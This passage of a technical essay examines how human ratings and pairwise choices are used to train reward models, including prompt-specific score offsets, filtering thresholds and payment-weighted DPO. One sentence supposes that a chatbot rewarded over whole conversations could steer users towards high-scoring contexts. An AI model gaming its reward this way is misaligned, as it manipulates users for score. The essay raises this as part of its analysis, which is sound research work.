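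Cleaning the data may also have contributed. Averaging several raters' scores removes noise, which should make the share larger, so averaging can't be the cause by itself. Dropping disputed prompts could move the share in either direction. If people disagreed most about prompts where every response was mediocre, dropping those prompts would remove some of the variation between prompts. The unfiltered ratings would help settle this.

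These explanations can all be partly true. The two datasets can't separate them because, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 differ in who wrote the responses, who rated them and how. The near-zero share therefore doesn't prove that people judge each response against others of its kind.

A large share would not prove that people use a common scale either. In a collection of Reddit discussions, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 49% of the variation in votes for replies (on a logarithmic scale) lay between posts, and 39% after they adjusted for each post's exposure. Replies to a popular post may collect more votes without being any better.

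### Do ratings and choices agree?

The share depends on ratings, and researchers had doubts about ratings even within a single prompt. One reason is that Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that people's ratings and direct choices disagreed 59.4% of the time, according to the detailed results. The paper's introduction says 58%, but this appears to be the figure for an AI annotator.

Most of these disagreements involve a tie. On 27.5% of the 500 pairs, the two responses had equal ratings but people who compared them picked a winner. On 17.5%, the ratings differed but the comparison ended in a tie. Both methods produced a winner on 41.5% of the pairs, and in about a third of those cases (14.2% of all pairs) the winners were different.

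Some of the contradictions resemble the reversals Hsee found with ice cream. In one case, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but annotators who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

Whether people rated responses or chose between them also affected which AI model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from an AI annotator, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then compared the picks with responses from a reference model. When people chose between responses, picking with the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the rating-trained one. When people rated the responses instead, the choice-trained model lost its advantage, with gains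 of 4.3 and 5 points respectively.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found much better agreement. They used the prompts and responses of HelpSteer2, where annotators had rated both responses and then, in the same task, said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Annotators could not declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. After the researchers merged the answers of the three most similar annotators, the correlation between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90.

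Direct contradictions between ratings and preferences became rare. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on 6,667 of these pairs, all with an overall preference. The preferred response had the higher helpfulness rating in 5,494 of them, an equal rating in 1,052 and a lower rating in 121, or 1.8%.

The improvement has several causes that are hard to separate. Annotators in HelpSteer2 gave ratings and preferences in one sitting, so they could make the two consistent, whereas Bansal and colleagues collected them independently. HelpSteer2's pairs also came from different sources, while Bansal and colleagues compared responses from one small model, which were probably closer in quality. Wang and colleagues also cleaned the HelpSteer2 data by removing outlying answers, disputed pairs and pairs with no clear winner. This raised agreement between annotators' preferences from 0.49 to 0.88, on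 a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Even with this care, ratings miss some differences. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating. A five-point scale has too few steps to express every difference people can see when they compare two responses directly. Conversely, 7.4% of pairs had different ratings but no overall preference, which Wang and colleagues attribute mostly to annotators' disagreements averaging out.

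The 0.90 correlation between ratings and choices supports the ranking of answers within each prompt, but not comparisons between prompts, because shifting all of a prompt's ratings by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged.

The labels for preference strength also vary in meaning across prompts. The guidelines tell annotators to choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, but also when there are major differences in readability and formatting. A correct dose of paracetamol is therefore "much better" than a dangerous one, and a well-formatted packing list may be "much better" than a messy one. Someone who reads the labels as measures of how much better an answer is would conclude that the two improvements are equal.

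### How people use a longer scale

One possible remedy for having too few steps is a finer scale. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used one with 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models. The participants wrote their own prompts and rated the responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, because the researchers worried that people would anchor on the number or carry it over from one conversation to the next. Participants got no guidelines about what makes a response good.

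In the first turn of a conversation, up to four models answered. The highest-rated model then continued alone and gave two responses to each further message. These pairs were more alike in style and content than the first-turn answers, and people also gave them more similar scores. This is evidence against the most extreme kind of relative rating, in which people stretch even small differences over the whole slider. Participants apparently took the size of a difference into account, though how they judged it may have varied by topic.

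People also bunched their ratings near the top of the slider when they judged specific qualities, such as whether a response was well written. This is to be expected, because the researchers asked about these qualities only for each participant's favourite model. But bunching makes gaps between ratings hard to interpret, because someone who has given a good response 95 has little room to show that another is far better. Bansal and colleagues found similar bunching on a scale of 1 to 7, where about 80% of responses scored above 4 and people often gave the maximum.

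Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider is more demanding than a simple choice, which adds noise to each person's scores, and that it makes scores less comparable between people. This also makes it harder to compare prompts. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a low average for one conversation could mean that the models answered badly or that the participant rarely uses the top of the slider. Each person had about six conversations, so an analyst could subtract that person's average score, but this would also remove any real difference between people who asked easy questions and people who asked hard ones.

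Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem in their ranking of the models by turning the scores into wins and losses between responses to the same opening prompt, with a 5-point threshold for ties. In another analysis, they averaged the raw scores to estimate how satisfied a population would be with each model, so the size of the gaps between scores matters there.

### The experiment that is missing

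Annotators in HelpSteer, HelpSteer2, PRISM and the study by Bansal and colleagues never had to choose between responses to different prompts, so these datasets provide only indirect evidence about whether judgments are comparable across prompts.

The first part would find out why the between-prompt share differs so much between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. Researchers would randomly assign annotators to rate the same set of prompts and responses in one of two ways. One group would rate a single response to each prompt, and the other would rate two responses one after the other, as in HelpSteer2. In the first group, different people would rate the two responses to a prompt, so that one annotator's strictness would not be mistaken for a difference between prompts. If the share were high in the first group and near zero in the second, contrast within pairs would be the likely cause. If it were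 near zero in both, either annotators were rating relative to the prompt or response quality did not differ between prompts. With two responses per prompt, about 2,000 prompts would be enough to estimate a small share to within about 0.04.

The second part would distinguish those last two explanations by asking other people to compare responses to different prompts. The most informative pairs would be responses that got the same rating separately, such as a rhyme and a medical answer that both scored 3. One group would choose the response that more completely does what its user asked, and another would choose the one that does its user more good. If the ratings measure how fully a response meets its request, the first group should not consistently prefer either response in such pairs. If the second group nearly always chose the medical answer, that would show a difference that people can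 see clearly but the ratings don't capture.

An even split would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the two responses are equally good or that people have no settled way of comparing them. Based on the small-improvement argument, researchers could test this by improving the rhyme slightly and asking again. If the split stayed even, even though most people could see the improvement, a single score would not describe their judgments.

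It would also be worth having half of the people read twenty excellent rhymes before choosing, and the other half twenty poor ones. If the first half then chose the rhyme much less often, direct comparisons of responses would depend on context in the way Mellers and Birnbaum found with dots and circles.

Finally, some participants should see all four responses and say whether replacing the clumsy rhyme with the neat one is a bigger improvement than replacing the wrong dose with the correct one. The researchers would need to ask this directly because choices between single responses can't show it.

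## Does it matter that reward models learn only from same-prompt comparisons?

Most reward models learn from choices between two responses to the same prompt, yet they score every response on what looks like a single scale. Those choices don't show how the scores for one prompt should line up with the scores for another. This does no harm when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt, or even when she trains a chatbot to earn higher scores, but it can do a lot of harm when she uses the scores to filter a dataset that mixes responses to different prompts.

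### Why same-prompt choices leave the offsets open

Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score a reward model gives to response *y* to prompt *x*. Now take any function *c*(*x*) of the prompt alone. It could be 100 for every prompt about medicine and −7 for every prompt that asks for a rhyme. Adding it to the scores gives a second reward model:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

For two responses to the same prompt, the offset cancels:

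$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so the two reward models give the same probability to every same-prompt choice. Training adjusts the scores to maximise the probability of the annotators' actual choices, so this objective does not favour *r* over *r*′.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that if *c* can be chosen freely, the between-prompt share of a reward model's scores can take almost any value from 0 to just under 1 without changing any prediction about same-prompt choices.

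Training on absolute ratings does fix the offsets. The model then learns by minimising the squared gap between its scores and the ratings. For *n* responses to one prompt, with scores *r*ⱼ, ratings *h*ⱼ and errors *e*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the average squared error into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

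The first part depends only on the gaps between responses to the prompt. The second depends on how far the prompt's average score is from its average rating, and it is the only part that an offset changes. Suppose the neat and clumsy rhymes have ratings of 4 and 2, and a reward model gives them 1 and −1. A model that gives them 4 and 2 predicts the choice between them equally well, since both models give the neat rhyme an 88% chance of being chosen. But the first model's squared error on the ratings is 9 instead of 0, all from the second part.

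The offsets then reflect whatever standards the raters used, including any separate ones for rhymes and medical answers. If a model learned HelpSteer2's ratings perfectly, its scores would have about the same underlying average for almost every prompt.

### What sets the offsets in practice

A reward model trained on same-prompt choices still gives each prompt's responses some average score. If the choices don't determine that average, it must depend on the network's design and incidental details of training.

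A reward model uses the same neural network to score responses to every prompt, and the network tends to give similar texts similar scores. Comparisons on one prompt can therefore affect scores on others, even if no annotator has compared responses across those prompts. For example, if the network learns from hundreds of medical prompts that responses with dangerous errors usually lose, it may give low scores to other responses with such errors. If every response to a new prompt contains a dangerous error, the network may correctly score them all low, although nobody has compared them with responses to other prompts.

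The same flexibility can produce meaningless offsets. The network might raise the scores of all responses to a prompt equally because of the prompt's topic or length, and training on same-prompt choices would not correct this. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the reward model's comparison of a poem with a piece of code "is not grounded".

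There is some evidence that chance affects the offsets between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models repeatedly on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, changing only the random seed, and used them to score HelpSteer's responses. The between-prompt share of the scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 among five small Bradley-Terry models, but only from 0.42 to 0.48 among five models of the same size trained to predict the ratings. The contrast was weaker on HelpSteer2's own responses, where the ranges were 0.34 to 0.56 and 0.29 to 0.46, respectively. The share is an imperfect way to detect changes in the offsets because it also depends on the score gaps within prompts.

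Developers also adjust the scores by convention, mostly to keep training stable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over a sample of prompts and the original language model's responses to them.

OpenAI used a different zero point for InstructGPT, the model it described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model learned from every pair within each ranking. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how well the model fits those rankings, so after training the researchers added one that gave responses written by human annotators an average score of 0. This constant fixes only the average over all prompts, so a score above 0 does not necessarily mean that a response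 is better than a typical human answer to the same prompt. For example, human-written rhymes could average 5 and human-written medical answers −5.

The convention in *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) is less innocent than it looks. The reward model's scores fluctuated a lot during training, so the developers added a penalty that pulls scores towards zero. Unlike a single constant, such a penalty affects each prompt separately. Suppose it is the sum of the squared scores of the two responses in a pair, *a* and *b*. Adding an offset *c* changes the penalty to

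$$(a+c)^2 + (b+c)^2$$

which is smallest when *c* = −(*a* + *b*)/2, in other words when the pair averages zero. If the network could choose every offset freely, and the gap between the two responses were 2 points for both prompts, the neat rhyme and the correct dose would each score 1. The penalty thus amounts to a mild assumption that every prompt received equally good responses. A shared network can't follow it exactly, and a small penalty would pull only weakly, but it does push the offsets in a direction that no annotator chose.

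### Which uses does an offset affect?

Suppose responses A1 and A2 to prompt A score 3.0 and 2.0, and responses B1 and B2 to prompt B score 1.0 and 0.0. Adding 2.5 to both of B's scores fits the annotators' choices equally well, and the table shows the result.

| | Original scores | After adding 2.5 to prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for prompt A | 3.0 and 2.0 | 3.0 and 2.0 |
| Scores for prompt B | 1.0 and 0.0 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
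| Predicted chance of choosing B1 over B2 | 73% | 73% |
| Best response to each prompt | A1 and B1 | A1 and B1 |
| Average lead of a chatbot that writes A1 and B1 over one that writes A2 and B2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best two of the four responses | A1 and A2 | B1 and A1 |
| Responses that score above 1.5 | A1 and A2 | All four |
| Average for prompt A minus average for prompt B | 2.0 | −0.5 |

In best-of-*n* selection, a chatbot writes *n* responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A per-prompt offset doesn't change which response is kept, because it raises all *n* scores equally.

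Prompt-specific offsets also don't change the comparison of two chatbots on identical prompts, because both chatbots receive the same offsets. However, a one-point lead may still mean more on one prompt than on another.

Some methods of training a chatbot avoid the problem. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes responses, receives a reward score for each, and becomes more likely to write the high-scoring ones. In a popular method called GRPO, the chatbot writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the developer subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. B's original scores of 1.0 and 0.0 become 1 and −1, and so do the shifted scores of 3.5 and 2.5. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO therefore never needs scores for different prompts to share a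 scale.

### Why the best chatbot doesn't depend on the offset

The method used for InstructGPT works with the scores themselves, so the offset doesn't disappear at the start, but it still doesn't affect which chatbot is best.

Developers usually don't maximise the reward alone, because a chatbot could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the chatbot they started with. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the chatbot answers prompt *x* with *y*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) the probability for the starting chatbot. For one prompt, the objective is

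$$J_x(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two chatbots, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they are identical.

To find the maximum, define a new chatbot by reweighting the starting one:

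$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective removes π₀ and leaves

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

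The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. Adding *c*(*x*) to the reward multiplies every term in both the numerator and *Z*(*x*) by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{c(x)/\beta}}{Z(x)\,e^{c(x)/\beta}} = \pi^*(y|x)$$

Suppose the starting chatbot writes only the neat rhyme and the clumsy rhyme, equally often, and β is 2. If the rhymes score 4 and 2, their weights are *e*² and *e*¹, so the best chatbot writes the neat rhyme 73% of the time. Scores of 104 and 102 give the same percentage.

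One network has to answer every prompt, so no real chatbot reaches this optimum on all of them. The offsets still can't change which chatbot scores best on the objective, because they add the same amount to every chatbot's score when averaged over the training prompts.

The argument assumes that the chatbot doesn't influence the prompts it receives. This was true in InstructGPT's training, where each round consisted of a random customer prompt and a single response. A developer might instead score every answer in a long conversation and add up the scores. Each answer would then be part of the context for the next, and the chatbot could raise its total score by steering users towards contexts with high offsets.

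Offsets can also slow training without changing its goal. With an offset of 100, every response the chatbot tries gets a high score, and the small differences that should guide training are harder to detect from a few samples. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's expected score removes most of this noise without changing the average update.

### Filtering, thresholds and averages

The offsets do affect the result when a developer filters a pool of responses to different prompts. In the example, she keeps both of A's responses if the offset she adds to B is below 1, the best response to each prompt if it is between 1 and 3, and both of B's responses if it is above 3. The annotators' choices are consistent with all three selections. The offsets in a real reward model could help or hurt the selection, depending on whether they carry information about quality, and the proof does not show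 whether they do.

A fixed threshold can also keep a different share of responses when the prompts change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six reward models and chose, for each, the threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half of the prompts, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, the thresholds kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

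The offsets may still have been right, because HelpSteer2's responses came from different sources and may have deserved higher scores. The kept responses had similar average human ratings in both datasets, about 3.2 to 3.4, but this is weak evidence of similar quality if annotators rated each response relative to its prompt. Either way, a developer who expected the threshold to keep about a third of her data would have kept about half.

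Comparing chatbots by their average reward-model scores is risky when they have answered different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with five small chatbots and 356 prompts. They formed four subsets of the prompts, two by length and two by topic, and randomly assigned one to each chatbot, never giving all five the same one. They did this 20 times, each time ranking the chatbots by average score. For four of the twelve reward models, the ranking always matched the one based on all the prompts, but for another four it differed in at least half of the repetitions.

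Offsets may not be the main reason. The chatbots might really be better at some kinds of prompt than others, and smaller samples give noisier averages. If offsets were the main cause, subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score should have improved the rankings. But it raised their agreement with a large language model's ranking by at most 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, and none of the improvements was clearly different from zero. Giving every chatbot the same prompts is the simplest way to avoid the problem.

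Even tiny changes to a prompt can shift a reward model's scores. Demir and colleagues wanted chatbots to give equally good answers to prompts that differ only in the user's race or gender, when that difference is irrelevant to the request. Comparing the average score of the answers to each version could be misleading, because the reward model may have a different offset for each version, creating a gap even if the answers were identical. One reward model they tested scored the same response higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. One of their solutions is to swap the demographic words in the answers and score both sets of answers under the same prompt.

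If a reward model scores every answer to one version of a prompt higher by the same amount, standardising scores within each prompt, as GRPO does, would remove that advantage. It would not change which answers score highest within each version, so if warm answers score highest when the prompt mentions a woman and direct lists score highest when it mentions a man, the chatbot will still learn to answer the two versions differently.

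### When the ranking within each prompt is the weak part

A developer might check a reward model by correlating its scores with trusted labels over thousands of responses to many prompts. This correlation depends both on how well the model ranks responses to the same prompt and on how well it compares responses across prompts. Suppose the original scores in the example, 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, were the true qualities of the four responses. A reward model that gave the shifted scores would still order the responses to each prompt correctly, but the correlation over all four would be zero.

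The opposite can also happen. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge by asking it to grade responses from 0 to 100. He used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, with four responses to each prompt from two large Llama models. Each response had a reference label between 0 and 1.

Over all the responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels. Once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both the scores and the labels, the correlation was only 0.27. Most of the variation was between prompts: 74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the labels. The overall correlation is the sum of a part from the prompt averages and a part from differences within prompts:

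$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$$

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, agreement about responses to the same prompt contributes only 0.06 to the overall correlation. The remaining 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had better responses on average, which doesn't help anyone choose among the four responses to one prompt. That 0.41 implies a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompt averages.

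Landesberg measured the practical cost by the judge's recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

The judge's recovery was 21%, so picking its top response captured about a fifth of the possible gain over a random pick. For example, if four responses had labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick would average 0.74, the best pick would get 0.90, and a recovery of 21% would correspond to about 0.78. The judge chose the best response on 31.6% of prompts, not much more than the 25% expected from guessing.

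The judge's coarse scale was part of the problem. It used only about 20 different scores, and two-thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. Landesberg took 3,662 pairs with tied scores but different labels, showed the judge both responses together, and asked which was better. It chose a winner 98% of the time and agreed with the labels in 78.5% of cases. People's ratings in HelpSteer2 hid some differences in the same way. But direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test of best-of-four selection that accounted for the extra comparisons it required.

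In a smaller test on 500 prompts, all five of the other judges, like GPT-5, had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. GPT-5.2 had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts and a recovery of 69%, while Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.31 and 0.23 and a recovery of 19%.

These results are weak evidence about human judgment, because Landesberg used labels released by an earlier project without reconstructing them from people's votes, and nothing in the paper shows that they are human ratings. The full set also included deliberately bad responses, which visitors to the site presumably never saw. GPT-5.2's unusually high agreement with the labels could mean that it is an excellent judge, or that a similar model produced the labels. Differences between prompts also account for a much larger share of the variation in these labels than in HelpSteer's human ratings, where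 the share was about a quarter.

Landesberg considers overall correlation often appropriate for comparing chatbots, as opposed to choosing one response. But when the chatbots answer the same prompts, the prompt averages cancel in this comparison too, so the difference between two chatbots depends only on how the judge scores their responses relative to each other on each prompt. A judge could achieve a high overall correlation by recognising hard prompts and still rank the chatbots in the wrong order.

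## Can choices show which improvement matters more?

When two chatbots answer the same prompts, prompt offsets cancel, so a developer can compare their scores without knowing whether a 3 for a rhyme matches a 3 for a medical answer. But many changes to a chatbot make some answers better and others worse, and she can add up the gains and losses only if a one-point difference matters as much on one prompt as on another. People's choices between responses to the same prompt don't establish this, because they show how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much the difference matters.

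### Gaps measured in units of noise

The Bradley-Terry model treats annotators' judgments as equally noisy on every prompt. Suppose instead that the noise has a scale *s*, which is larger on prompts that people find hard to judge. If the two responses have true qualities *q*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ, the chance that an annotator prefers the first is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_i - q_j)/s}}$$

Suppose the true gap between the better and worse response is 2 on each of two prompts. On the first, where the noise scale is 1, annotators prefer the better response 88% of the time. On the second, where the noise scale is 4, they prefer it only 62% of the time. The usual formula leaves out the noise scale *s*, so a reward model that fits both sets of choices will have a gap of 2 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second.

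Differences in noise between prompts can put two improvements in the wrong order. Suppose correcting a paracetamol dose is worth 6 points and tidying a rhyme is worth 2, but the noise scale is 4 for medicine and 1 for poetry. Annotators then choose the correct dose 82% of the time and the tidier rhyme 88% of the time. The fitted gaps are 1.5 (6/4) and 2 (2/1), so the rhyme seems the bigger improvement.

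Economists have the same problem when they estimate how much people value the features of a product or policy from their choices. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, explain that such choices reveal only a combination of preference and noise, and that researchers expect noise to vary with the complexity of the task. In one of their examples, 68 of 318 people apparently chose at random between plans for protecting birds. An analyst who lets the noise differ between groups could conclude, perhaps wrongly, that such people want the same things as everyone else and are just less consistent. Similarly, if annotators split evenly between two medical answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that annotators can't detect.

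More annotators would make the estimated preference rate more precise, but even an exact rate gives only the ratio of the quality gap to the noise, not the size of the gap itself.

The opposite difficulty arises when nearly everyone agrees. A preference rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and a rate of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9. If every annotator makes the same choice, no finite gap fits perfectly. Whitfill and Slocum, in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare removing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerously wrong health advice. Nearly everyone would approve of both changes, so the choices would make them look equally important.

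Disagreement between annotators distorts the gaps too. Suppose 40% of annotators are nurses who recognise a dangerous dose and prefer the correct answer by 6 points. The other 60% don't notice the error and prefer the wrong answer by 2 points because it is better formatted. On average, annotators prefer the correct answer by 1.2 points, but only 47% choose it, so the fitted gap is slightly negative. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses this kind of bias and finds that fitting one reward model to people with different preferences underweights preferences with low variance. The nurses' preference has low variance in that they make the same choice almost every time.

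Developers might learn how strongly people prefer a response from how quickly they choose it. *ResponseRank* trains reward models to put a larger gap between two responses' scores when the annotator chose quickly, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Some annotators are faster than others, so the method ranks choices only within groups, such as one annotator's choices. In simulations, it matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data.

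Speed may still be a poor guide to importance across prompts. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to check a drug dose. Grouping choices by type of task would avoid this problem, but the method would no longer directly compare improvements to rhymes with improvements to medical answers.

### Why the best chatbot can remain hidden

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no procedure using only same-prompt choices can pick the most preferred model in every case. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, as in the earlier example of two people who agreed on the better rhyme and the better dose but preferred different models. Those two people made identical choices, so any such procedure picks the wrong model for one of them.

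The theorem assumes that developers can't build every possible chatbot. If they could, they would build one that gave the best response to every prompt, and same-prompt choices would be enough to identify it. Trade-offs arise because one network has to answer every prompt and because developers penalise it for moving far from its starting point.

Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs while training a chatbot by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from choices without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 comparisons held out of the training data. Average error fell, but error rose on 27% of the comparisons. Training therefore helped on some prompts and hurt on others, but better training might have prevented some of the losses without giving up the gains.

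The result also concerns what a procedure can guarantee, and doesn't show that choices usually lead to the wrong model. It assumes that each choice reveals only which response is better. If annotators choose with some randomness, and the noise is the same on every prompt, preference rates contain information about how much better one response is than another. The case against Bradley-Terry therefore also depends on whether that assumption about noise is realistic.

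### A common unit without a common zero

Economists face a similar question when they compare policies that help some people and harm others. Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that adding up people's welfare requires comparing their gains and losses, but not their absolute levels. Kevin Roberts worked out in 1980 which social choice rules are possible with different kinds of comparison between people. If we treat prompts like people, adding up their scores requires a common unit but not a common zero point.

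Suppose model A gives a correct dose of paracetamol but writes a clumsy rhyme and a messy packing list, while model B gives a wrong dose but writes a better rhyme and packing list. The scores in the first column are in a common unit.

| Prompt | Original scores, A and B | Zeros changed | Unit changed for the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | 1 and 2 | 11 and 12 | 1 and 2 |
| Packing list | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
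| Dose | 10 and 5 | 6 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Total | 13 and 10 | 19 and 16 | 5 and 6 |
| Better model | A, by 3 | A, by 3 | B, by 1 |

Adding 10 to both rhyme scores and subtracting 4 from both dose scores changes the totals but not A's lead. Dividing the dose scores by 5 puts B ahead, even though the order within every prompt stays the same. B also leads if we count prompts won, by two to one.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this. Two reward functions *r*₁ and *r*₂ always rank models in the same way when summed over prompts if, and only if,

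$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The offset *b*(*x*) can differ between prompts, but the multiplier *a* must be the same for all of them.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to AI systems that learn from human feedback. Arrow showed that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One way to avoid this result is to compare the size of people's gains and losses. In Whitfill and Slocum's setting, however, only the developer's preferences count, so she can settle the trade-offs by deciding what she wants, without weighing one person's claims against another's.

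Adding up scores also assumes that a large enough gain on one set of prompts can make up for any loss on another. This assumption is false for a developer who would never accept a dangerous medical answer, however good the rhymes became.

Choices can reveal the trade-off if people choose between models instead of between single responses. Someone who reads all six responses and prefers model A has shown that the better dose outweighs the better rhyme and packing list combined. Reading every response is practical for three prompts but not for thousands. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that someone might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose chatbots.

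### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to put a price on each improvement instead of comparing whole models. An annotator saw two responses to a prompt, ranked them, and stated the most she would be happy to pay to get the better one. Unlike ordinary ratings, dollar amounts show how many times more one improvement is worth than another, since $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least if the sums are small enough that each extra dollar matters equally.

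They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five annotators, some students and others freelancers who had rated AI responses before. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and a dataset from Anthropic. The annotators said the payment question made each comparison take roughly 6% to 10% longer. In one high-value example, the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error code, and the payment was 6.34. In a low-value example, both responses explained the phrase "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative, and the payment was 0.13.

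To learn from payments, they changed the DPO objective. A chatbot trained by DPO has an implied reward for each response, which depends on how much more likely the response is than under the starting chatbot. For a payment *w* to move from response *y* to *y*′, the new method minimises

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_0(y'|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} - w\right)^2$$

The first two terms are the implied rewards of the two responses, so training moves the difference between them towards the payment. Ordinary DPO uses only which response was preferred.

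When predicting payments kept out of training, this method had an average squared error 55.92% lower than ordinary DPO's. Annotators' payments therefore contain a learnable pattern that their choices don't fully capture. But the comparison favours the payment method, because it was trained to predict payments. A model could also predict payments well even if they were a poor measure of what an improvement is worth.

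Whitfill and Slocum also point out that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This argument is weaker, because Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in judging a given pair. The true gaps can have any distribution across pairs.

### Did payments produce better chatbots?

Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose between the responses to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred as a whole. Over 401 cases, training on payments favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in those the payment method was right 92% of the time and the choice method 33%. (Ties counted as correct for both.)

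Payments were thus better than a count of wins at predicting how people resolved trade-offs, but the two methods agreed in 353 of the 401 cases, so payments were usually unnecessary. The same annotators stated the payments and gave the overall verdicts, so the experiment shows that people are fairly self-consistent but doesn't show that others would share their priorities.

In a second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the annotators with a reward model and trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the exact gaps between the model's scores. The chatbot's average reward was 50% higher than with DPO. This shows how useful the gaps would be if developers could measure them without error, which they can't do with people's stated payments.

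The third experiment trained the same kind of chatbot on the real payments. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained chatbot favoured the response that people preferred.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
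| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payment method did no better overall, but it did better on the more valuable improvements and worse on style, as we would expect if it had shifted training towards what annotators cared about. When Claude judged importance, which is a fairer test than using the payments themselves, the advantage was 3 points, with no margin of error reported. The result also depended on how strongly training kept the chatbot close to its starting point. Across all comparisons, the payment method led by 15 points with the weakest of three settings, and there was no difference with the strongest.

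### Can stated payments be trusted?

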